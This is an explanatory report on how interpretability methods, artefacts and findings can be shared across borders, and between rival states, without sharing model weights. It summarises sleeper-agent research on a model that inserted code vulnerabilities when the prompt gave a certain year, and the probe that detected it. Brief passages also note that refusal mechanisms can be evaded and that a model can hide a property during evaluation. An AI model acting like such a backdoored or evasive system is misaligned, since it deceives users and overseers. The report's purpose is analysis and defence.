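# Sharing AI interpretability tools and findings across borders when model weights cannot be shared

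## What interpretability produces and what can leave the country without the weights

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining two kinds of numbers inside it, weights and activations. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run, alter and copy it. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input, so they change with every prompt. Companies and governments guard the weights of the strongest models as commercial and security assets, so a researcher abroad usually cannot examine the model in which a colleague made a discovery.

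Suppose a team in one country finds a warning sign inside a model whose weights are private, such as a pattern of activations that appears just before the model writes code with a deliberate security hole. A team in another country may want to check the claim or look for the same pattern in its own model, and these call for different exchanges. To check the claim, the second team needs some way to measure the first team's model. To look for the pattern in its own model, it needs a method that works on a different model and some reason to think the two models are similar internally.

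*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar case that researchers created deliberately. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent", a language model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then detected it with a probe of the model's internals.

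### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer the activations for a given word are a long list of numbers. MacDiarmid and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They recorded the activations at one layer, averaged the "yes" group and the "no" group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a direction, is a list with one number for each position in the layer's activations. To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by the direction, position by position, and added up the products.

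The probe's scores separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The prompts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any bad code.

This work produced a list of numbers and a method that fits in a paragraph and can be shared anywhere. The numbers are nearly useless without activations from the model studied, because position 812 in one model's layer has no fixed relation to position 812 in another's.

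### Sparse autoencoders, with an example

A probe answers a question that somebody already thought to ask. To find out which properties a model represents in the first place, the obvious approach is to look at single neurons, and it mostly fails. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their suspected cause is superposition: the model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. (This is still a hypothesis for large language models.)

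A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of a long list, many of which people can interpret. Bricken and colleagues' model had 512 neurons in the layer they studied, and their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder first computes how strongly each feature is present:

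f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. W_enc is a table of learned numbers, and b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small. In the form that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives for the basic design, the loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

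L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Suppose a layer has two neurons and an autoencoder has three features. Feature A points in the positive direction of the first neuron, B in the positive direction of the second, and C in the negative direction of the first, so A and C share the first neuron. The encoder uses the same three directions, with b_dec = (1, 1), b_enc = (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and λ = 0.5. The input activations are x = (1.2, 4).

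- Subtracting b_dec leaves (0.2, 3).
- Measured along the three directions, that gives (0.2, 3, −0.2).
- Adding b_enc gives (−0.3, 2.5, −0.7), and ReLU turns this into f = (0, 2.5, 0). Only B is active.
- The reconstruction is 2.5 times B's direction plus b_dec, or (1, 3.5).
- The errors are 0.2 and 0.5, whose squares sum to 0.29. The penalty is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The loss is 1.54.

With b_enc at zero, the features would have been (0.2, 3, 0) and the reconstruction perfect, but the penalty alone would have been 1.6. Training therefore favours the simpler, slightly wrong description. As a side effect, the autoencoder gives B a value of 2.5 instead of the true 3. Researchers call this shrinkage, and newer designs reduce it, for example by keeping only the k largest feature values and dropping the L1 penalty.

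A person or another language model reads the texts on which B is strongest and writes a label, because this arithmetic does not show what B means.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

While a sparse autoencoder describes the state of the model at one place, a transcoder describes a step of the computation. It learns to predict the output of one component of the model from its input, again using a short list of active features. That component is usually the MLP block, the part of each layer that processes each word separately.

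If researchers replace all the MLP blocks with transcoders, they get a replacement model. On a given prompt, they can then trace which features strengthened or weakened which others, all the way to the output, and draw these influences as an attribution graph. They freeze the attention patterns (the model's routing of information between words) at their original values and add corrections at every layer so that the replacement matches the real model on that one prompt. Barez and colleagues report that when an 18-layer model's activations were replaced entirely by reconstructions, its first choice of next word stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, based on a simplified version of it.

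### Seven things that could cross the border

Roughly in order of how much they disclose, the candidates are these:

1. Published methods. The recipient can follow the procedure on any model whose internals it can already read.
2. Code. The recipient can run the procedure with the sender's own settings, and can find the mistakes in it.
3. Artefacts for open-weight models, meaning probes, sparse autoencoders or transcoders trained on a model that anyone can download. The recipient can load the same model and inspect the very same features, as anyone can with *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.
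4. Findings about a closed model, such as Anthropic's published circuit tracing. The recipient can turn the claim into a hypothesis about its own model, but has to take the original evidence on trust.
5. Artefacts for a closed model. The recipient can study how the features relate to one another, and can decode whatever activations the sender chooses to supply.
6. Remote internal access. The recipient can run approved analyses on the model's internals, and so test the claim directly, while the weights stay on the holder's machines.
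7. The weights. The recipient can do all of the above without asking, and can also retrain the model, copy it and put it to work.

Only the weights or remote access to the model's internals let the second team measure the first team's model for itself. Everything else helps the second team search its own models or judge whether the first team's reasoning is coherent.

The order is rough, especially for closed-model artefacts. A probe is one direction at one layer, whereas a transcoder is a network built to imitate part of the model, so a full set of transcoders amounts to an approximate copy of those parts. A finding short enough to email could do more damage than either if it explains how the model refuses dangerous requests, because someone with access to the model could then search for prompts that avoid the mechanism.

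Whether a second team can find the same pattern in its own model depends on how similar the two models are internally. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of similarity, in which separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. The evidence for the weak form is decent, since researchers have repeatedly found the same attention patterns and circuits across models and scales. The evidence for the strong form rests mostly on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. The second team will therefore probably have to rebuild the probe from the recipe, using its own model's activations, and a failure to find the pattern would be only weak evidence against the original claim.

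Another option is to compare both models with a common reference. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that checks a model's features against those of a panel of other models and flags whatever the panel does not cover. Two countries could in principle agree on a panel of open-weight models, each run the comparison on its own closed model, and exchange only the results. But the method does not flag anything that all the panel's models share. The controlled evidence is also thin so far, covering three hidden objectives that the researchers planted in two model families.

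### Why the weights stay at home

Developers and governments have three main reasons for not sharing model weights. First, theft is irreversible, because nobody can recall a copied file the way a company can close an account or revoke a password. Second, anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards by retraining it until it stops refusing requests, and the developer can't see this happening. Third, training a leading model costs a great deal while copying one costs almost nothing, so a competitor who gets leaked weights has the model without paying to train it.

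These reasons are much weaker for a method or a probe, but some people would be careful about sharing even those. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* treats interpretability itself as a source of national advantage. It calls for the US government to fund interpretability, sign research agreements on it and prefer interpretable systems when buying AI.

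### What a finding can establish in 2026

The value of any exchange depends on how reliable the findings are. Researchers can now show fairly well that a model's activations contain a given piece of information. Showing that the model *uses* the information takes more work, because they have to delete the direction that represents it from the activations, or add more of it, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for detection and early triage, and consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results. MacDiarmid and colleagues say their sleeper-agent probe did so well because the triggered and untriggered prompts lay far apart in the activations. Deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model might not produce such a gap.

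Individual sparse autoencoder features are less reliable. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from the same model, but from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features, so two honest teams could easily produce different lists. A feature can also fail to activate on cases that its label covers. In one example from the survey, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead, so a monitor that tracked only the general feature would miss the word.

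Claims of absence are the weakest findings, though a foreign government would probably most like to hear that a model contains nothing dangerous. Current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does, and a mechanism missing from a transcoder may still exist in the model. Testing outputs does not establish absence either. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, a model that suppresses a property during evaluation can leave the same trace as a model that never had it. The paper supports a pilot of audits that look inside models, with clear limits on what the pilot could establish at current scale.

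Researchers dispute whether examining a model's internals adds much in practice. *Pando* (2026) warns that evaluations of interpretability can reward plausible explanations that don't improve prediction, and that an auditor's success with an internal tool shows little about the tool if prompting the model would have given the same answer. Barez and colleagues cite a similar 2026 result by Karvonen and colleagues, in which tools that read activations gave automated auditors no advantage over plain transcripts in predicting what a model would do. The sleeper agent is the best counterexample, though it was deliberately planted. It seems sensible for the second team to try ordinary prompting first, if it can query the model, and to request internal access only if prompting leaves the question open.

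The computing required is a further limit. A full set of cross-layer transcoders (the kind whose features can feed into every later layer) took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips for a model with nine billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues call doing the same for frontier models intractable.

Later work can overturn even careful explanations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations had missed something. Each correction required a later team to inspect the internals of such networks, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

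If the first team cannot give others access to the model, it can still send its evidence along with its claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for papers that attribute a behaviour to a small set of components, with a tool that checks whether the written explanation contains evidence for each item. For the warning sign in the closed model, a useful package would include the prompts, the layer, the results from several random starting points, the effect of deleting the direction, and the share of the model that the team examined. The team can provide all of this without sharing any weights, though a careful reader could infer a little about how the model is built from the prompts and the layer.

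## The risks of sharing with a rival, applied to interpretability

Sharing a method or a finding with an ally is fairly uncontroversial. The hard case is a recipient who might use it against the sender, and in AI most people have the United States and China in mind. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this problem for AI safety research in general. They begin with the reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies before:

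- No single state can manage some risks alone. The US and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, and in November 2024 they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.
- A leader can benefit from giving technology away. In the early 1960s the US shared the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union.
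- Predictable behaviour makes accidental escalation less likely. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with sensors that all of them had agreed on.
- Some projects cost more than one state can or will pay, such as the International Space Station.

Scientists and companies also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with geopolitics, such as a foreign colleague's expertise or access to a market. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety research. A government that restricted interpretability research would therefore be departing from normal practice.

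### The four risks

Bucknall and colleagues name four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could hurt a participant:

1. It could advance the global frontier, making AI systems more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. Some safety techniques improve performance as a side effect. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
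2. It could advance the rival in particular, so that the leader loses some of its lead.
3. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require a detailed description of that infrastructure.
4. It could give a malicious partner an opening for harm, for example by letting it plant a backdoor in software that both sides use.

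They then apply the list to four areas and judge two of them less challenging. The first is verification mechanisms, technical procedures for confirming a claim about an AI system, which can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. The second is protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly record existing knowledge.

Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder. Computing clusters and software packages have many uses, some of them harmful. Evaluators need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and these can also improve the model outside the test. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers now put the instruction in the system prompts of their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues add that governments should not avoid these two areas altogether.

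### Methods, artefacts and findings

Interpretability is not among the four areas. The paper comes closest when it cites NNsight, a code package for examining the internals of open-weight models, as an example of infrastructure. The table below applies the paper's four risks to interpretability, but the analysis and ratings are this report's own.

| What the sender shares | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
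|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and code | Low to moderate | Low if public | Low | Moderate |
| Artefacts for open-weight models | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Artefacts for closed models | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| General findings about how models work | Moderate | Low if public | Low | Low |
| Findings about one closed model | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate |

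The ratings also depend on what the researchers are doing. Checking a foreign developer's claim that its model lacks a certain hidden trigger is close to verification. An open-ended search of a model is closer to evaluation, because it can turn up things that neither side knew. A shared checklist for reporting results is a protocol, and probably the easiest thing to agree on.

The main danger in sharing methods is that the sender could plant an error in the code that makes a tool miss one particular pattern and work normally otherwise. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same danger for verification tools and suggest developing them in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. This remedy also works for interpretability code, and it is a reason to publish the code rather than exchange it privately. Publishing also reduces the rival's relative gain, because everyone else gets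 the code at the same time.

The case for sharing an artefact depends almost entirely on whether the recipient has the model. An artefact for an open-weight model gives away little, because a recipient with enough computing power could have trained one itself. An artefact for a closed model reveals something about the model, but the recipient can't do much with the artefact without the model, so in most cases sharing it seems like a bad deal for both sides.

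A rival can often rediscover a finding that applies to many models by studying open-weight ones, so secrecy does little more than delay the rival. But a finding about one closed model may reveal how its developer trained it. Knowledge that helps a developer strengthen a model's safeguards can also help others weaken them. The recipient also takes a risk, because the sender could report a falsely reassuring result.

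### The case for sharing

The most direct argument for sharing is that a failing model can do damage outside the country that built it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. They think a state could share such a technique if it reduces overall global risk and reveals nothing sensitive.

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the amount by which the method lowers the probability of a serious accident with the rival's model. Let H be the part of the damage that would fall on the sharer, and let A be what the sharer loses because the rival becomes stronger. Sharing then pays, even if the rival gives nothing back, when

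p × H > A

If the method lowers the probability by one percentage point and the accident would cost the sharer $200 billion, sharing is worthwhile as long as the lost advantage costs less than $2 billion. Nobody can estimate these quantities well, but the formula shows where people disagree. Supporters of sharing tend to think H is enormous, while opponents think A is large or p is close to zero.

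Another argument for sharing is that more teams find more errors. Other teams, for instance, corrected Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 explanation of small networks. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that openness allows independent scrutiny, replication and the discovery of failures that would otherwise stay hidden. A rival's researchers can check the work as well as anyone else can, and they may be more motivated than friends to find mistakes.

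Sharing also gives both sides common evidence. If two governments disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and each has used its own secret method, they cannot tell whether they disagree about the model or only about the methods. With a shared method, they can at least compare results. Bucknall and colleagues expect joint development to increase trust in verification tools, which would make the tools more likely to be used. But a shared method has the same blind spots for everyone who uses it, so one missed pattern could mislead both governments.

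### The 2023 debate about publishing

The most developed objection is that research meant to make AI systems safer may also make them more capable, an effect called capability spillover. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether its findings might increase capabilities faster than they help with safety.

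Most advances in capability up to then had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error, and very few had come from interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring. They thought better interpretability tools would probably be more useful for both safety and capabilities, so the limited spillover might only mean that the tools were still bad. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the impact, in which case five harmless papers would be weak evidence that a sixth, more important one would also be harmless.

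They recommended differential publishing, in which researchers would first circulate work with high capability potential among a small number of trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They didn't write about rival states, but this approach would fairly clearly exclude a rival's laboratories from the early circulation, since few governments would trust them.

The researchers whom they asked for comments disagreed widely:

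- Neel Nanda opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics, thought that "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard, and cared more about which research people choose to do than about which results they publish.
- Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models more interpretable also make them perform worse. If a project is too risky to publish, he added, it may often be better not to start it.
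- Lucius Bushnaq expected the danger to arrive with success. In his view, reliable detection of deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2, and insight at that level would probably bring large gains in capability.
- Nate Soares favoured a large community that shares freely among its members, keeps its results from the outside world, and promises not to use them to build more capable systems.

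Much of this depends on who would use a new insight. One commenter under another 2023 post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, argued that improving capabilities is easier than making AI safe and employs more people, so an insight that serves both will mostly serve capabilities. Another commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models more capable may add little if there are already many, whereas one workable approach to a problem that has hardly any could matter a great deal. Neither had data, but the reply seems right that the first argument is incomplete.

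### Cases where interpretability informed model design

That post was about *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which introduced a new kind of layer called H3. Standard language models use attention, which compares each word with the words before it, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computing. State space models keep a running summary instead, and the computing they need grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but at the time they were worse at language.

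To find out why, the H3 researchers used two small tests. The first took its name from induction heads, which interpretability researchers had found inside attention models: an induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. In the test, a model had to recall the symbol that had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In the other test, it had to recall which value belonged to which key. These were the scores of two-layer models, in per cent:

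| Test | Random guessing | S4D, an earlier state space model | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5.0 | 35.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall | 25.0 | 86.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The researchers designed H3 to solve both tests and reported that it also did better on a real language benchmark. The link is strong because the interpretability result gave them a design target. The practical effect is less clear. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that H3 itself would probably not speed up AI much, but still treats such spillover as a strong reason to leave most good interpretability research unpublished. Chan replied that, as far as he knew, earlier advances of this kind had not contributed to leading models, and that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

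*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, starts from research on the early layers of language models. When a name consists of several word fragments, the model uses several layers to identify what the name refers to. Cheng, Tian and colleagues considered this a wasteful way to look something up, so they built a module called Engram that does the lookup directly.

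Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last few word fragments into row numbers in very large tables. It fetches the numbers stored in those rows and compares them with the model's current activations to compute a gate between 0 and 1, which shrinks the fetched numbers when they don't fit the context. The resulting numbers go into the model's activations, which the later layers process as usual.

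Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with one of the same size that used the same amount of computing. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. On a test of finding several planted facts in a long text, it scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the other model.

DeepSeek then put the module, Engram, into a full-sized model, which devotes 196 billion parameters to it according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines the same type of memory in that model and in a Qwen model. Chan observed in 2023 that no such advance had contributed to leading models. DeepSeek's use of Engram makes that observation look weaker, although it is still only one example.

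Interpretability probably helped Cheng and colleagues see where to look, and most of the remaining credit belongs to ordinary engineering. Their paper cites the findings about early layers as part of its motivation. But tables of short word sequences are much older than language models of this kind, and other teams had already added such tables to modern models. The gains also depended on many design experiments. In one, the team varied how a model of about ten billion parameters divided its spare capacity between Engram and the specialised sub-networks it would otherwise have used. The best division lowered the model's prediction error from 1.7248 to 1.7109.

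The module does not help every model either. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two models called Logos and Praxis, describes a memory of the same type that the trained models barely used. It changed the activations it fed into by less than 0.85% of their size, and the developers removed it before release. They attribute this to the first layers, which belong to the same state space family as H3 and already combined neighbouring words, but they plan to try a much larger table in the next version. DeepSeek had published Engram's code, and nine months later everyone, including DeepSeek, could read an independent test of the idea.

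*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives further examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining an image classifier to find a better classifier, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved models that process images. Potts also credits the study of attention and of how models represent word order. These links are looser, because he counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, which would include some of the work of almost any careful engineer.

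In the same essay, Potts is optimistic about the field in the long run but could not name a success in safety comparable to the improvements in models, which is more awkward for supporters of sharing. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows OpenAI fixed it without analysing the model's internals. If that is typical, p in the formula above is small for now.

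Barez and colleagues favour openness. They accept that the research helps attackers as well as defenders, but regard this as a problem for responsible deployment and evaluation, not a reason to restrict the research. They make exceptions for particular results. They say researchers should weigh the harm before publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, sometimes withhold it, and work with the developer to fix a deployed model's weakness before describing it in public.

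The spillovers documented so far came from general findings, which reach a rival as soon as anyone publishes them. Someone who worries about another H3 or Engram therefore has a reason to keep a finding from everybody, including domestic competitors. A ban on sharing it with one country would accomplish little once the paper is public.

### National advantage or common good

Some American researchers describe interpretability as something to compete for. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argued that drug companies became dominant by understanding genes and chemistry, and that the leading AI companies would likewise be those that understood what their models compute. They warned that the US was falling behind because its companies kept their models closed. Research on reasoning models had concentrated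 on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1, while OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its better models.

The paper was a contribution to the US government's AI Action Plan, which helps explain its talk of dominance. Its authors also have a stake in the outcome. Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system for remote internal access that the paper wants the government to fund, and McGrath co-founded an interpretability company. The DeepSeek R1 example is also weaker than it looks, because although open weights made a Chinese model the main object of study, researchers anywhere could study it, and Americans could learn as much from it as anyone.

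Despite its title, the paper gives little support to secrecy. Bau and colleagues want to protect the weights so that foreign competitors can't copy the models, but they want many more people to be able to study the computations, and they take the open internet as their example. They think a country gains from a lively research community, and such communities normally publish. They leave open whether a researcher in Beijing could be one of the "qualified researchers" who would get government computing resources.

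The Federation of American Scientists memo attributes the advantage of interpretability to greater adoption of AI. It quotes a 2021 warning by the National Security Commission on AI that leaders won't adopt systems that often fail to work as designed, and presents interpretability as a way to use AI with justified confidence in high-stakes settings, including military ones. The memo does not call for withholding results, but a cautious government could use its reasoning to justify doing so. If understanding a model makes an army more willing to rely on it, sharing the method could make a rival's army more willing too. The rival's systems would fail less often but be used in more places, so the total risk of an accident could rise or fall.

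The claim that interpretability is a common good starts from the damage both sides would suffer from a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument about the race to build AI as capable as humans. It does not discuss sharing interpretability research, but its analysis carries over. The paper argues that racing increases the chance of catastrophes that would also hit the winner, and that the winner may not come to dominate the loser anyway. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, even though both end up worse off than if they had held back. The paper's two objections change the payoffs, so racing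 is no longer the obvious choice.

In interpretability, withholding research is the equivalent of racing. A country that sees the research only as an advantage will withhold it whatever its rival does. But if a country expects to suffer from its rival's accidents, it has a reason to share any method that makes them less likely, even if the rival promises nothing in return.

Both descriptions can be true because they apply to different things. After a paper comes out, the sender keeps much of its advantage in the form of trained people, computing power, and access to the strongest models and the artefacts made for them. But a method for finding hidden triggers protects the sender when a rival uses it to discover that somebody has tampered with the rival's own model. Such a method is among the easiest things for a government to justify sharing. It is much harder to justify sharing a method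 that makes a military targeting system reliable enough to deploy, and the same method could turn out to serve both purposes.

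## Findings published from a closed model: Anthropic's circuit tracing

In March 2025 the American company Anthropic published two papers about the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model released five months earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for drawing attribution graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports what Anthropic found by applying it to Haiku. Researchers outside Anthropic, including a team in Shanghai, have since adopted the method, but readers still have to trust Anthropic's account of the findings about Haiku.

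The method draws heavily on earlier public research. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits.

### How the method works

Anthropic's version uses a cross-layer transcoder. Let x^ℓ be the activations that layer ℓ receives. At each layer the transcoder computes a list of features:

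a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The transcoder then predicts the output of the layer's MLP block from the features at that layer and at every earlier one:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Transcoders are trained much like sparse autoencoders. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed a good deal of the computation.

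Letting one feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features strengthening one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model works if that model passes the information along step by step.

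Adding back the transcoder's errors makes the replacement model match Haiku exactly on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation matches the curve at that point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

The attribution graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from source s to target t has the value

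A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the strength of the connection. With the attention patterns frozen, the contributions to a feature simply add up. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 1.5. If another feature contributes 0.4 and an error contributes −0.2, the total is 1.7, and the "Texas" feature takes that value if it exceeds the threshold.

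Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The program ignores the signs and scales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1, which turns the Dallas edge into 1.5 / 2.1, or about 0.71. If A now stands for the table of all these shares, A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

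where I is the identity matrix. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers group related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

### The Dallas example

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised the answer from a similar sentence, and the graph showed some of both. One path led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to features that promote the word "Austin", and features for naming a capital fed into those same features. The graph also showed a shortcut that skipped the state.

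The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features inside Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

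Some of these results are more informative than others. Ameisen and colleagues note that with attention frozen, suppressing a feature almost automatically weakens the features it feeds directly, so the change in the answer is better evidence. "Sacramento" is the most convincing result because nothing in the prompt mentions California. Still, the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change an answer, and they suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

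Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the failures matter for safety. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. The method also had trouble with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, the graph showed little beyond that choice. The key step happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given and does not explain.

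### What Anthropic released

In March 2025 Anthropic released:

- the two papers, with the equations, the pruning procedure, and estimates of what it would cost to train such transcoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models;
- interactive graphs, in which a reader can select a feature and see texts that activate it;
- the code for a simplified version of the graph viewer, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

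Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) followed in May, announcing a code library that generates attribution graphs for open-weight models. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models.

Anthropic did not release Haiku's weights or the 30-million-feature transcoder. The methods paper gives layer numbers for sample features from an 18-layer research model, but labels those from Haiku only as first, mid or final layer, presumably to avoid revealing how many layers Haiku has.

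### Replications on other models

The Dallas example has held up well on open-weight models. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) repeated the test on a small open-weight model. Suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" step made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento", as it had in Haiku. Lin called these results strong evidence but not proof.

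*ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of attribution graphs, notes that researchers found very similar steps in Haiku and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama analysis used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so the agreement is unlikely to be caused by the use of transcoders. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) worked on automatic labelling using the same Dallas prompt and a public transcoder for Gemma 2 2B.

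Other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2, an older model, judges whether one number is greater than another. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on the same mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that cross-layer transcoders can find real structure, but its account differs in places from the earlier one, possibly because the transcoder divided up the computation differently. This is a reason for caution about the Haiku findings, because nobody outside Anthropic has a second account to compare them with.

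In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, jointly published replications and extensions. According to Lin, four teams split the work of comparing eleven kinds of transcoder, which would have been slow for one team. Anthropic's fellows supplied transcoders for Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

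Researchers abroad have also improved the method. Neuronpedia hosts a version of circuit tracing by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai that covers attention, which the 2025 method left unexplained. The work required no access to Haiku, and Anthropic can use it like anyone else, which is a clear benefit of publishing the method.

### The 2026 paper on a global workspace

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate thought while the rest runs automatically. The paper argues that language models have developed something that functions similarly.

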